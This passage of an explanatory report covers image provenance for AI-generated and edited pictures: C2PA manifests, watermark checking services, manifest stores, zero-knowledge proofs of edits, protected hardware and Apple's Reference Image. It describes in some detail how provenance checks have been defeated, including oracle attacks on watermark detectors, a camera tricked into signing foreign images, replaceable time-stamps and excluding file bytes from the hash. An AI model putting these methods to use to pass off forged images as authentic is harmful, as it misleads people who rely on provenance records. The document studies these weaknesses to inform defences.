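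The first check shows that the key holder signed the embedding. The second shows that the copy still resembles the signed picture, which prevents an attacker from moving the watermark to another image. Fairoze and colleagues proved that this design would work if its components were good enough. Current embeddings aren't good enough, because an attacker who can force a collision can make a different picture pass the second check.

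Size is another obstacle, because a common type of digital signature takes up 64 bytes, twice the capacity of a 256-bit watermark, even before the embedding is added. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would confirm only that the copy resembles what the signer approved. If the embedding tolerated small changes, the check might still pass after someone removed the passer-by.

Companies can instead offer a public checking service without publishing the method. In 2025, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's and Google's watermark detectors were not available to the public. By September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues could use free checking tools from both companies. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines C2PA manifests, SynthID and a verification service. These services make checking much easier, but an attacker can submit altered pictures repeatedly and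 learn from the results which changes defeat the detector. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and suggest using several watermarks or different keys to make it harder.

### Who keeps the records

A surviving watermark can lead to an edit record only if someone has stored the manifest and will release it. C2PA calls a database of manifests a manifest repository, while Young and colleagues call it a manifest store. Adobe runs one for its own service. The Content Authenticity Initiative has outlined a future system for searching several companies' stores, since someone who finds a picture may not know which company holds its record.

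Young and colleagues leave open whether stores should form a central collection or a decentralised network, and who should have access. A central collection would be easier to search, but a failure or attack could affect every lookup. An attacker might overload it just before spreading a false picture, so that people couldn't check it. If companies ran separate stores, a record might disappear when one of them closed its service. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes that a consortium maintain a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls.

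A store that keeps dated records could help photographers. Suppose someone makes a slight AI edit to a genuine flood photograph and uses the new record to dismiss the picture as synthetic. The photographer could point to the earlier manifest in the store. A photographer working in secret might reasonably refuse to use the store, because the same entry could help the authorities identify them.

Storage also creates wider privacy risks. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* discusses C2PA data as a new source of information that organisations can store and use. A store may contain prompts, thumbnails, times and device details from millions of images. It may also log lookups, which could let its operator see who is investigating which picture. Checkers can avoid this risk if the manifest is still attached to the image, because they can read it on their own computers.

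Restricting access to journalists and investigators would reduce some of these risks, but the stranger looking at the picture of the flooded street could no longer check it. The company could also delete a manifest from its store, for example if the prompt contained the user's home address. Copies of the picture that preserved the watermark would still carry an identifier, but nobody could use it to retrieve the edit history.

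## Forged signatures and false records

A checker who has the record of the flooded street, from the file itself or from a company's store, still has to decide whether to believe it, starting with the signature. A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the statements are true or that the key's owner meant to sign them. In 2025 and 2026, two researchers produced false camera records without stealing a key, each by getting a genuine device to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

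### From the key to the trust list

Anyone can make a key and sign with it, so a signature from an unknown key proves little. A checking tool relies instead on the signer's certificate and C2PA's trust list. Certificate issuers have to follow C2PA's certificate policy to join the list. Issuers and product makers also go through the conformance programme, in which they sign a legal agreement with C2PA and provide evidence that they meet its requirements. C2PA publishes a list of conforming products.

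A failure anywhere in this chain can produce a false record with a valid signature. A thief could copy a key, or a program could use it without permission. An issuer could certify a product with a serious flaw or lose control of its own keys.

C2PA defends its use of ordinary certificates by pointing out that websites and signed PDFs have relied on the same technology for decades, but there have been some serious failures in that time. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) reported recovering several private keys belonging to eMudhra, a certificate issuer, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone with an issuer's private key can create certificates in other companies' names, and checking tools may accept them until someone removes the issuer from their lists. The case didn't involve C2PA, but C2PA's trust list depends on issuers in the same way.

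C2PA used an interim list of trusted certificate issuers while it set up its conformance programme, then froze the list on 1 January 2026. Certificates from that list remain usable until they expire. C2PA says its Verify website shows records signed with them as trusted, with a disclaimer that they follow an older version of the trust model. Organisations can also add issuers of their own, so a newspaper's internal tool may accept a camera that a public website doesn't recognise. An issuer's absence from a trust list is therefore a reason to find out who signed the record, but it isn't proof of forgery.

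### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs after the owner loaded a certificate through the company's online service, Imaging Cloud. Nikon described the function as a beta version.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, the weakness was in the multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with a raw image already on the memory card. The camera didn't check whether the stored image came from a camera with signing enabled. Horshack used a second Z6 III, which had no certificate, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then used the signing camera to combine that image with a completely black shot. Everything visible in the result came from the uncertified camera,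 but the picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check.

Horshack later had the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera signed an input it should have rejected.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to a notice reproduced the next day in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). New users could no longer get certificates, but existing users could keep signing pictures unless they connected their cameras to Imaging Cloud, which would have removed the certificate. According to Nikon's manual, an unconnected camera still shows a revoked certificate as valid.

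Later that month, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* prints the email, in which Nikon adds that the credentials on users' pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had used the camera honestly therefore lost their credentials along with Horshack.

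Golaszewski and colleagues say the revocation took effect in November 2025, but the evidence favours September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, published in the month of the discovery, reports that Horshack's pictures already failed when he made a tool check for revocation. The November date also conflicts with the researchers' own summary of 23 April 2026, which describes a tool accepting the pug picture "over six months later". That would put the revocation before 23 October 2025.

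Revoking the certificates had little effect on what people saw, because the available checking tools didn't look for revocations by default. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to change this. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the pug picture in 2026, Adobe's Inspect tool showed the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming tool, showed it as invalid. Neither showed the revocation, so even Verifieddit's users wouldn't have learned why the signature was invalid.

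### The 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues then examined the standard as a whole, studying version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking tools and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers write the exchange between the signer, the time-stamping service and the checker as precise rules, then use software to look for cases where honest participants end up with different information.

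Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it met none of them. Two of the goals were the standard's own security claims. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the signer and the checker should agree on the time-stamp, conforming tools with the same version and trust lists should reach the same result, and a tool should detect a change to any part of the file.

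Failing the three additional goals is a weakness in C2PA's design, but C2PA never promised to meet them. The finding against the two promised goals depends mainly on revocation. An attacker with a compromised key can sign a new false record, and a tool that doesn't check whether the key has been revoked will accept it. The analysis doesn't show that someone without the image generator's key could rewrite the generator's statements about the flooded street. The researchers describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested" and attribute the problems to how C2PA uses it.

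#### Replaceable time-stamps

To issue a trusted time-stamp, an outside service signs the time *t* together with a hash of the software's own signature, σ:

τ = Stamp(*h*(σ), *t*)

The time-stamp protects the signature but is added after the software signs, so the signature doesn't cover it. Someone can therefore replace the time-stamp without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

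An honest service certifies only the current time, so a replacement time-stamp can make a picture look newer than it is, but not older. This could still discredit a genuine photograph. If a photographer signed a picture of a flood on Monday and an opponent circulated a copy with Thursday's time-stamp, the opponent could claim that someone had faked the picture after the first news reports.

#### Records that expire

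Time-stamps also keep old records usable. A certificate is valid for a limited period, and a checker needs a time-stamp to confirm that the signing took place within it. If the signer had no internet connection, other software can add a time-stamp later, but only before the certificate expires. Without a time-stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the file.

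Golaszewski and colleagues found that a signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record like this could expire while the office still had to keep the file. Google (2025) describes the same problem for photos taken without a phone signal, such as at a remote waterfall. Its Pixel 10 phones address this by producing time-stamps on the device, so the checker has to trust the phone's clock as well as its camera.

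#### Optional revocation checks

C2PA made revocation checks optional partly to protect privacy. Under the method it allows, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a tool asks the issuer about a particular certificate, so the issuer could learn that someone is examining a picture signed with it. The alternative is a certificate revocation list, which a tool downloads in full and searches locally. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy better than OCSP, but C2PA forbids them.

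Signing software can fetch the certificate's status when it signs and store it in the manifest, so that the status doesn't have to be looked up later. The stored status shows whether the issuer had already revoked the certificate, but it can't reflect a flaw discovered afterward. A forgery from the Z6 III's first week could have included an accurate record that its certificate was in good standing.

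Another choice is how far back a revocation should reach. Under C2PA, records can remain valid indefinitely even if the issuer later revokes the certificate, and a revocation can apply to only some signatures, depending on their time-stamps. If a thief steals a camera on 1 June, for example, its owner's pictures from May can stay valid. The rule is less helpful when a product was flawed from the start, as the Z6 III was, because no date separates the safe signatures from the suspect ones.

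#### Bytes outside the signature

The Pixel 10 Pro's false location was possible because C2PA lets signers leave some bytes out of the hash, for privacy or for technical reasons. A PNG file, for example, contains checksums that the software has to correct after it inserts the manifest, so the hash can't include them.

A dishonest signer can exploit the same rule much more aggressively. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) produced a signed picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for a draw on 28 August 2026. Its trusted time-stamp was from several hours before the draw. The time-stamping service had worked correctly, but Buchanan had put the entire file outside the hash. The signature and time-stamp therefore covered no image data, and Buchanan could edit the numbers afterwards without invalidating either. None of the checking tools that Buchanan could find flagged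 the picture as unusual.

This result is more serious than the changed location because the image itself was unprotected. The method also makes earlier dates possible, which replacing a time-stamp alone doesn't. But Buchanan needed the ability to sign, so a stranger couldn't use the method to alter the picture of the flooded street and keep the image generator's existing signature.

#### Conflicting tools and self-reported conformance

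As with Nikon's pug picture, Golaszewski and colleagues found that tools could give users contradictory answers about the same file, including about whether AI had generated it. The researchers attribute this partly to missing information, such as which version of the specification the signer followed, and partly to policies that give tool makers too much freedom.

The conformance programme should reduce such differences, but the researchers say that it relies largely on makers' own reports. It sets no security requirements for checking tools and doesn't examine a product's source code or how it works in practice. C2PA says the programme allows third-party testing and "guarantees interoperability". Both descriptions could be accurate if outside testing is optional. However, two conforming tools gave opposite results for the pug picture, so the guarantee didn't hold in that case.

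### What C2PA and the vendors answered

C2PA replied to earlier critics in a September 2025 paper, seven months before Golaszewski and colleagues published their analysis. C2PA argued that certificates are an established technology, that the specification shouldn't be blamed for software that implements it badly, and that the conformance programme exists to catch such software. At that time, C2PA had not commissioned an independent review of its specifications, although it listed two public reviews, including the NSA guidance.

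In the Nikon case, it is fair to blame the implementation rather than the specification, which didn't require the camera to accept unsigned images. This defence is weaker for revocation, because a tool can skip the revocation check and still follow the specification. It doesn't help with excluded bytes or replaceable time-stamps, which are both part of the design.

Nikon responded quickly, and Horshack told PetaPixel that the company had done everything it could. Golaszewski and colleagues say that Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of their suggestions. Young and colleagues stress that version 2.3 newly allows certificates to reflect how secure the signing environment is. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4 addressed none of the concerns in the analysis and still permits the kind of exclusion that Buchanan used in the lottery picture.

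### Signing on a user's own device

The image generator in the flooded street example runs on a company's servers, while the editing program probably runs on the user's own computer. The generator's signature is therefore much stronger, even if both companies are equally honest.

When the program runs on a server, the user sends a request and receives a signed file, but has no access to the program or the key. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of a personal computer usually has administrator rights and can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. An altered editor could use AI to remove the passer-by, record the edit as a colour adjustment, and get a valid signature on that entry.

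Young and colleagues suggest keeping the key in secure hardware and assembling the manifest in a protected part of the computer. But if an ordinary program outside the protected part reports that the user brightened a picture, the protected part signs an entry for brightening even if the report is false. Closing this gap might mean moving sections of the editor into the protected area, limiting which programs can request a signature and refusing statements that users type. The safest design for the technical entries could therefore exclude stated reasons, such as "remove distracting passer-by", altogether.

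#### A forgery from a phone with the highest rating

Phones are better protected because their operating systems separate apps from one another and can report whether an app is running unmodified. In January 2026, Young and colleagues called the problem "relatively tractable" on current phones. In September 2025, Google announced that its Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security level C2PA had defined.

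*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a signature from that app. C2PA checks showed the image as an unedited photograph. YouTube also labeled one of Buchanan's forged videos as captured with a camera, but the label disappeared after he published the article.

Buchanan used a flaw to gain full control of the phone's operating system. The key never left the phone's security chip, but the chip signed whatever the compromised system sent it. Google's servers check that a phone's software is official and up to date before issuing certificates. The phone could still pass this check because the attack hadn't changed anything it covers.

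Google can fix software flaws, but Buchanan argues that some hardware flaws in phones already on sale can't realistically be repaired. A security update did block his first method on a Samsung phone, so protection varies between devices. The attack also requires control of a signing phone, which most people who post misleading pictures won't bother to obtain. A government or a well-funded propaganda group might obtain one, and its forgeries could do the most harm.

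Google's privacy measures make such forgeries harder to trace. The Pixel 10 uses a new key for each picture, so nobody, including Google, can link two pictures by their keys. This protects photographers who want to stay anonymous, but an investigator who identifies one forgery can't use its key to find others from the same phone.

#### What a security level adds

When an issuer grants a certificate, it assesses the product's design and current condition and records a security level in the certificate. A checker can use the level to distinguish a program on an ordinary computer from one with stronger protection. The level describes how hard the product should be to misuse, not whether someone misused it for a particular picture. Buchanan's image came from a product with the highest level, so a high level can't settle a dispute. A low level is more informative because it gives the checker a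 reason to look for other evidence.

Viewers may never see the security level. Young and colleagues note that no guidance yet exists on how security levels should affect what websites display. One website might show every valid record while another hides those with a low level, so a picture's history could appear on one site but not the other.

Signing only on servers would avoid many of these problems, but it would exclude people who need to record events without a reliable connection. It would also require photographers to send sensitive pictures to a company to get them signed. Young and colleagues therefore want secure signing on devices to become widely available, even though they don't think a conventional offline camera can provide high-confidence results.

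### Who vouches for each entry

Since version 2.0 of the specification, C2PA has allowed only one program to generate a manifest's signed claim, and that program must also be the signer. The certificate therefore names one product, even if several companies and a person contributed to the list of edits. In the full record of the flooded street, the people or companies that could know whether an entry is true are often not the ones that sign it:

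| Statement in the record | Who could know whether it is true | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| A model generated the picture | The AI company that ran the model | The AI company's |
| The user brightened it by 0.4 | The user and the editing program | The editor maker's |
| A fill model repainted the rectangle | The company that ran the fill model | The editor maker's |
| The repainting took place at 09:15 | The user, or anyone with an independent log | The editor maker's |
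| The purpose was to remove a distraction | The user | The editor maker's |

The first entry is the hardest to falsify because the company ran the model, wrote the entry and signed it on equipment that the user doesn't control. A forger would have to compromise the company's systems or persuade an employee to help.

The evidence for the brightening is weaker because a copy of the editing program recorded it on the user's computer, where the program's maker couldn't see the edit. A valid signature means the maker vouches that its software normally records edits correctly. The maker's reputation is at stake if the software has a fault, but it can't promise that nobody altered this particular copy.

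The record could include stronger evidence of the repainting. If the fill model runs on a server, the company that operates it knows which image it received, which area the user selected and what it sent back. But if the company returns unsigned pixels, the editing program has to describe the work on the company's behalf. The company could instead sign a manifest for the repainted picture before returning it, and the editing program could include that manifest as the parent. This would add another signature to the file, against C2PA's advice to sign seldom, but the extra evidence is worthwhile when an edit removes a person.

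Only the user can vouch for the purpose, so the maker should class it as "gathered" information. Even then, a viewer who sees the maker's name beside the purpose might assume the maker had confirmed it.

The user can also deny having made the edit. The Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers threat modelling, called it unfortunate that C2PA's security documents didn't explicitly discuss non-repudiation, the property that stops a signer from later disowning a signature. In the flooded street example, the software maker would find it hard to disown the manifest, but the person who removed the passer-by could say that someone else was using the program. A newspaper could address this by having each editor add a personal signature, but an anonymous social media user is unlikely to agree to that.

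### Fixes and their limits

Most of the weaknesses have plausible remedies. Golaszewski and colleagues propose several, including required revocation checks, independent audits and a time-stamped assertion inside the signed data. Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and that checking tools reject any other exclusion.

| Change | What it would make harder | What could still get through |
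|---|---|---|
| Required revocation checks | Using the Z6 III forgeries after revocation | Forgeries that nobody has discovered |
| A time-stamp inside the signed statements | Replacing the original date | A false statement signed on the correct date |
| Strict limits on excluded bytes | The lottery picture and the false location | A false statement in the protected bytes |
| Independent audits | Releasing a product with a flaw like the Z6 III's | Flaws that the auditors miss |
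| Signing on a server | Tampering by the computer's owner | A false account of a file that the user uploads |

Requiring revocation checks would probably help soonest, because the code already exists. PetaPixel reported that C2PA's developer kit could perform the check in September 2025 and that the tools left it turned off. Limiting exclusions would take longer, because C2PA would have to work through every file format it supports. Banning exclusions entirely would be simpler but would break formats that need them.

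Even with all these changes, someone could create a false record by displaying an AI-generated image of a flood on a good screen and photographing it with a signing camera. The camera would correctly record that it had captured a picture, with an uncompromised key, a current certificate and an accurate time. Buchanan expects attackers to turn to this method if phones become harder to compromise. Signing directly at the camera's sensor wouldn't prevent it, because the sensor would still receive light from the screen.

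A company with a legitimate certificate could also lie. If a state-controlled news agency signed a generated picture as a photograph, it would pass every check. C2PA or the certificate's issuer could act against the agency once someone exposed the lie, but by then the picture would already have deceived people.

Better signatures also would not stop someone from making a slight AI edit to a genuine flood photograph, then citing the record's accurate entry for that edit to claim the flood was invented. They would only make the entry more convincing. The best defence is a record that shows how small the edit was, together with the photographer's original.

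An editor could also type a false reason for an edit into an unmodified program on a secure server, and the signature would protect that reason from alteration just as well as a true one.

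## Proving that a recorded edit produced the image

A false entry can carry a valid signature because C2PA's signing process never tests whether the listed edits would produce the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* also describes attackers who strip a manifest and attach a new one with altered statements. With more than the signature to work from, a checker can sometimes test the entry itself. Call the picture before the edit *x*, the recorded edit with all its settings *f*, and the published picture *y*. If the entry is accurate, then:

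*f*(*x*) = *y*

A checker can repeat the edit, verify a mathematical proof that the equation holds, or rely on a protected computer that ran the edit and signed the result. Each method needs a trustworthy original image *x*. Otherwise, someone could present a slightly darker copy of a fake picture as the original and record an edit that brightens it. The equation would hold, but both pictures would be fake. An image generator, a camera or some other independent party therefore has to sign *x* before the editing starts.

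### Repeating the edit

In a replay, the checker runs *f* on the stored original and compares the result with *y*. Opposing experts in court do much the same when they repeat a forensic examiner's documented steps. For the flooded street, the checker would need these details:

| Edit | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Brightening | The exact amount and the editor's version |
| Generative fill | The mask, any prompt, the exact model version, the random seed and every other generation setting |
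| Crop | The position of all four edges |
| Export | The format, the quality setting and the version of the encoder |

The record must also give the order of the edits. Even the full example record from earlier would be insufficient, because it gives the seed and step count for the fill but not the scheduler or guidance scale.

Brightening and cropping are fixed calculations, so the same version of the same program should normally give the same pixels. Generative fill is less predictable, even with the right seed. The seed fixes the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, but not the order in which a graphics chip adds up millions of numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, for example:

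(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A diffusion model feeds the result of each step into the next, so tiny differences can grow. Results from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, may differ between releases and between types of processor even with identical seeds, according to the library's documentation. If the model runs only on its maker's servers, nobody outside the company can repeat the edit once the company retires that version.

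A checker could allow for this by accepting small differences, but that leaves room for small unrecorded edits. Suppose the checker measures the average difference per pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*)ᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of pixels, and the checker accepts any picture with *d* ≤ 1. If everything else matches exactly, an unrecorded edit that changes pixels by 60 on average can cover one-sixtieth of the frame. In the cropped flooded street, that is about 22,800 pixels:

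(1,336 × 1,024) / 60 ≈ 22,800

This is a square about 150 pixels on each side, large enough to hold a face or the text on a road sign.

A map of the differences is more useful than an average because rounding errors tend to be scattered, while an extra edit usually shows up as a cluster. The checker can also set a strict limit on differences outside the rectangle where the passer-by stood, since the fill shouldn't have changed anything there. This works only if the editing program pasted the original pixels back around the repainted area, because some models slightly alter the whole picture. Inside the rectangle, two runs might paint different kerbs, and the checker could conclude only that the model might have produced the published one.

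Replaying the recorded edits also requires the checker to see the original image. This helps when the question is how deep the water was, but it would reveal a child's face that a newspaper had blurred. The newspaper could let an outside expert run the replay in private, although readers would then have to trust the expert.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an edited picture, the checker has *y*, *f* and the original signer's public key *pk*. The editor's software, called the prover, claims to know an original *x* and a signature σ such that:

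Verify(*pk*, *h*(*x*), σ) = true and *f*(*x*) = *y*

The software turns each step of the hash and the edit into equations and computes a proof that it has values that satisfy all of them. The checker's software, called the verifier, tests the proof without receiving *x*. Most systems for images use a type of proof called a zk-SNARK, which is small and quick to check even when the calculation is long.

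A valid proof shows the checker that the key holder signed some original and that *f* turns it into exactly this picture, with no extra edit in between. The checker learns only as much about the original's appearance as *y* and *f* reveal. For instance, the checker can largely reverse a recorded brightening but can't recover pixels that a crop discarded. A public hash can also leak information. If someone covers a four-digit number in a screenshot of a form, an outsider could try all 10,000 possibilities and see which one gives the published hash. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this. Photographs are much less exposed, because sensor noise makes the hidden pixels nearly impossible to guess exactly.

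Secrecy also limits what the checker can learn. A proof of a crop doesn't show whether the crop removed a lamp post or the dry pavement next to a puddle, but a checker who replayed the edit would see what was removed.

Kang and colleagues' *ZK-IMG* (2022) describes some situations where replay can't be used. In one, a photographer wants to redact a picture and still show that it came from a certified camera. In another, both the original and the edited picture must stay secret. The paper's example is the photograph of President Obama in the White House situation room during the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which officials couldn't publish at the time. They could have posted a signed hash of the original, a hash of the edited version and a proof connecting them. When they later released the picture, they could have shown that it existed before the release and differed from the original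 only by the stated edit.

#### From tiny pictures to full-size photographs

Naveh and Tromer introduced the approach in *PhotoProof* (2016). An organisation could choose which edits to permit, such as crops, rotations and brightness changes, and anyone who made another permitted edit could extend the proof. The prototype took about five minutes to prove an edit to a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, and the proof was under 3 kilobytes. The generated street has 96 times as many pixels:

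(1,536 × 1,024) / (128 × 128) = 96

ZK-IMG extended proofs to high-definition pictures on ordinary hardware. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, proved edits such as cropping, resizing and blurring on 30-megapixel pictures, the size of a photograph from a professional camera. When the signer was a device with little computing power, such as a camera, a proof took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 per picture in computer rental. With a more powerful signer, it took just over three minutes and cost about $0.13. Checking a proof took less than a second. The faster case suits AI images because an image generator's servers can do the extra work when they sign.

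*VIMz*, by Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, reduced the memory needed to prove an edit. It works on a picture in small pieces and folds the separate claims into one. A mid-range laptop could prove edits to 33-megapixel pictures with about 10 gigabytes of memory. The proofs were smaller than 11 kilobytes and took under a second to check.

These computing requirements are low enough for a newspaper to prove the edits to its most important photographs, but still high for a website that processes millions of uploads a day. At three minutes each, proving the edits to a million pictures would take 50,000 hours of computing on the kind of machine that VerITAS used.

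Newer work has also looked for methods that need fewer computing resources but support fewer kinds of edit. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) criticises zk-SNARK systems for their proof sizes and checking times, and says that VerITAS needs significant computing power and bandwidth. The paper describes a signature that stays valid after a crop, even if the person cropping the picture doesn't have the signer's key. Any other change, such as brightening the picture of the flooded street, makes this signature invalid, so the method suits websites that only crop.

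*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the statements in a C2PA manifest instead of the pixels. A photographer might use such a proof to show that the recorded location is in a particular city without revealing the street, whereas C2PA's ordinary redaction removes the whole assertion. The proof concerns only what the record contains, so it would still be valid if the recorded location were false.

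#### Obstacles to everyday use

The hash can be harder to prove than the edit. C2PA commonly uses SHA-256, a hash function that computers calculate quickly but that becomes a very large set of equations in a proof. VerITAS avoids this by having the signer use a different hash. C2PA also hashes the file's bytes, while an edit works on pixels, so a proof that started from an ordinary C2PA signature would have to cover decoding the JPEG too. Camera makers and AI companies would probably need to add a second signature designed for these proofs.

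The proof covers only the exact pixels of *y*, so it no longer applies to a copy that a social network has recompressed. The network could extend the chain by proving its own recompression, but a platform that discards manifests today is unlikely to spend several minutes computing a proof for each picture.

Some proof systems also depend on secret random numbers from an initial setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several organisations can run the setup together so that the secret is safe as long as one of them destroys its share. A programming error in the equations could also make the system accept false proofs, and few picture editors could find such an error.

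#### Proofs of generative edits

Proving that a full-size generative model made an edit doesn't appear to be practical yet. PhotoProof, ZK-IMG, VerITAS and VIMz cover fixed operations such as crops, blurs and colour changes. Researchers have proved that particular outputs came from small neural networks, including a small diffusion model, but commercial fill models are far larger.

The amount of arithmetic explains the gap. Brightening the generated street takes roughly one multiplication for each of its three colour values per pixel, or about 4.7 million. Suppose the fill model needs a trillion operations per step and takes the 30 steps in the example record:

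(30 × 10¹²) / (3 × 1,536 × 1,024) ≈ 6.4 million

The fill would then take more than six million times as much arithmetic as the brightening. The trillion is an invented round number, and proving time doesn't rise in exact proportion to arithmetic, but faster computers alone won't make up for a difference this large soon.

A weaker claim is much cheaper to prove. The editor's software could show that the picture is unchanged outside the marked rectangle *R*:

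*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for every pixel *i* outside *R*

This needs no knowledge of the model. The checker would learn that the AI edit changed nothing outside a rectangle of 180 × 460 pixels, about 5% of the frame before the crop, and that everything else came from the signed original. The original contents of the rectangle would stay secret. In a real photograph of a flood, such a proof could settle whether AI had raised the waterline. It would also let others test what the software records in C2PA's region field, instead of having to trust it.

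### Running the edit on a protected computer

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that other programs, including the operating system, can't read or alter. It can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement that identifies the program it ran. For an image edit, a simplified attestation would look like this:

Sign(hardware key: *h*(program), *h*(*x*), *h*(*y*))

The checker compares the program's hash with that of a version that experts have inspected, then compares *h*(*y*) with the hash of the published file. The edit has to run inside the protected part. If an ordinary program makes the edit and then reports it to the protected part, the protected part may sign a false report. Young and colleagues warn of this problem when editing is done on personal computers.

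Protected execution can handle generative fill because the hardware runs the model only once, at close to normal speed. Nobody has to repeat the run or turn it into equations. Nvidia has supported protected execution on its data-centre chips since the H100. The original image can also stay hidden from the checker and, if the protection holds, from the company that owns the server.

An attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, broke that protection. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD servers, including Intel's attestation keys. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest operator would have. With an attestation key, the operator could attest to edits that never took place. A checker therefore has to trust the chip's maker, the people with physical access to the server and the program that ran.

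### Apple's Reference Image

In September 2026, Apple released Reference Image, a system that combines protected hardware in a phone with protected servers. It preserves a signed version of what the camera captured, so that viewers can compare it with the edited photo, but it doesn't certify the edits. Apple (2026) presents this as an alternative to C2PA-based systems, which it criticises because the history they certify begins only after capture and can be compromised at every later edit without viewers being able to tell.

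The feature is optional and works with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. It has two phases:

1. The image sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it. A security chip signs details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the signed result a digital negative.
2. If the user decides to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of protected servers. The servers turn the raw data into a viewable picture, and Apple signs it.

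Signing at the sensor addresses the weakness that Buchanan's Pixel forgery exploited, where a compromised operating system sent the security chip a false picture. On the new iPhones, a compromised operating system would still receive the sensor's data but couldn't change it without invalidating the signature. The developing stage also needs protection, because raw data isn't viewable until software has worked out the full colour of each pixel and adjusted the tones. In the passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), Apple says that experts can examine this software.

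Apple also handles time differently from C2PA. The phone regularly collects a signed time-stamp from Apple, about every 15 minutes on average, and gets another after the photo. If these show *t*₁ and *t*₂, the photo was taken at some time *t* between them:

*t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂

If a phone collected time-stamps at 09:00 and 09:09, a flood photo taken between them could be dated to within nine minutes. If the phone lost its connection at 09:00 and regained it at 15:00, the range would be six hours. Such a range is less precise than a clock reading, but it doesn't depend on the phone's clock being right.

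#### What happens when someone edits the photo

The user gets a normal photo they can edit freely and a Reference Image that stays unchanged. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) explains that anything the user erases from the normal photo remains in the Reference Image. Gregory works for the human rights organisation WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. According to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026), Apple's Photos app shows the two images side by side, and other apps can add the same feature.

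If someone had photographed a real flooded street and then removed a passer-by from the picture, a reader with both versions wouldn't need an edit record or a stated reason to see the passer-by standing in ankle-deep water in the original. The reader wouldn't know which tool had removed them or the order of the edits, but those details matter less when the original is available.

The same arrangement works poorly when an edit protects someone. A newspaper that blurred a child's face couldn't publish the Reference Image without revealing the face. It would need a zero-knowledge proof connecting the blurred picture to Apple's signed one, and Apple's description doesn't include such a proof. The feature also can't help with the AI-generated street in the main example, which never had a digital negative. Readers couldn't infer anything from the lack of a negative, because most phones can't make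 one. Apple doesn't offer the feature in China, and users in the European Union can develop and view Reference Images but not capture them on an iPhone 18 Pro.

#### Who has to be trusted

Every developed Reference Image carries the same signature from Apple, and Apple says that outsiders can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from one iPhone, but this contradicts Apple's description, as a reader pointed out in the comments. The anonymity applies only after development. Another reader quoted a warning on Apple's support pages that an undeveloped photo may reveal the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the zoomed frame.

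This anonymity makes the system depend more on one company. Apple certifies the sensors' keys, runs the time-stamp service and the developing servers, and signs the result. It also keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo, so that it can revoke a single picture or everything from a compromised sensor. Phones check for revocations against a list stored on the device, so they don't have to reveal to an issuer which picture they are checking. One of Schneier's readers worried that someone could abuse this power by compromising a journalist's phone and then having all of its pictures revoked.

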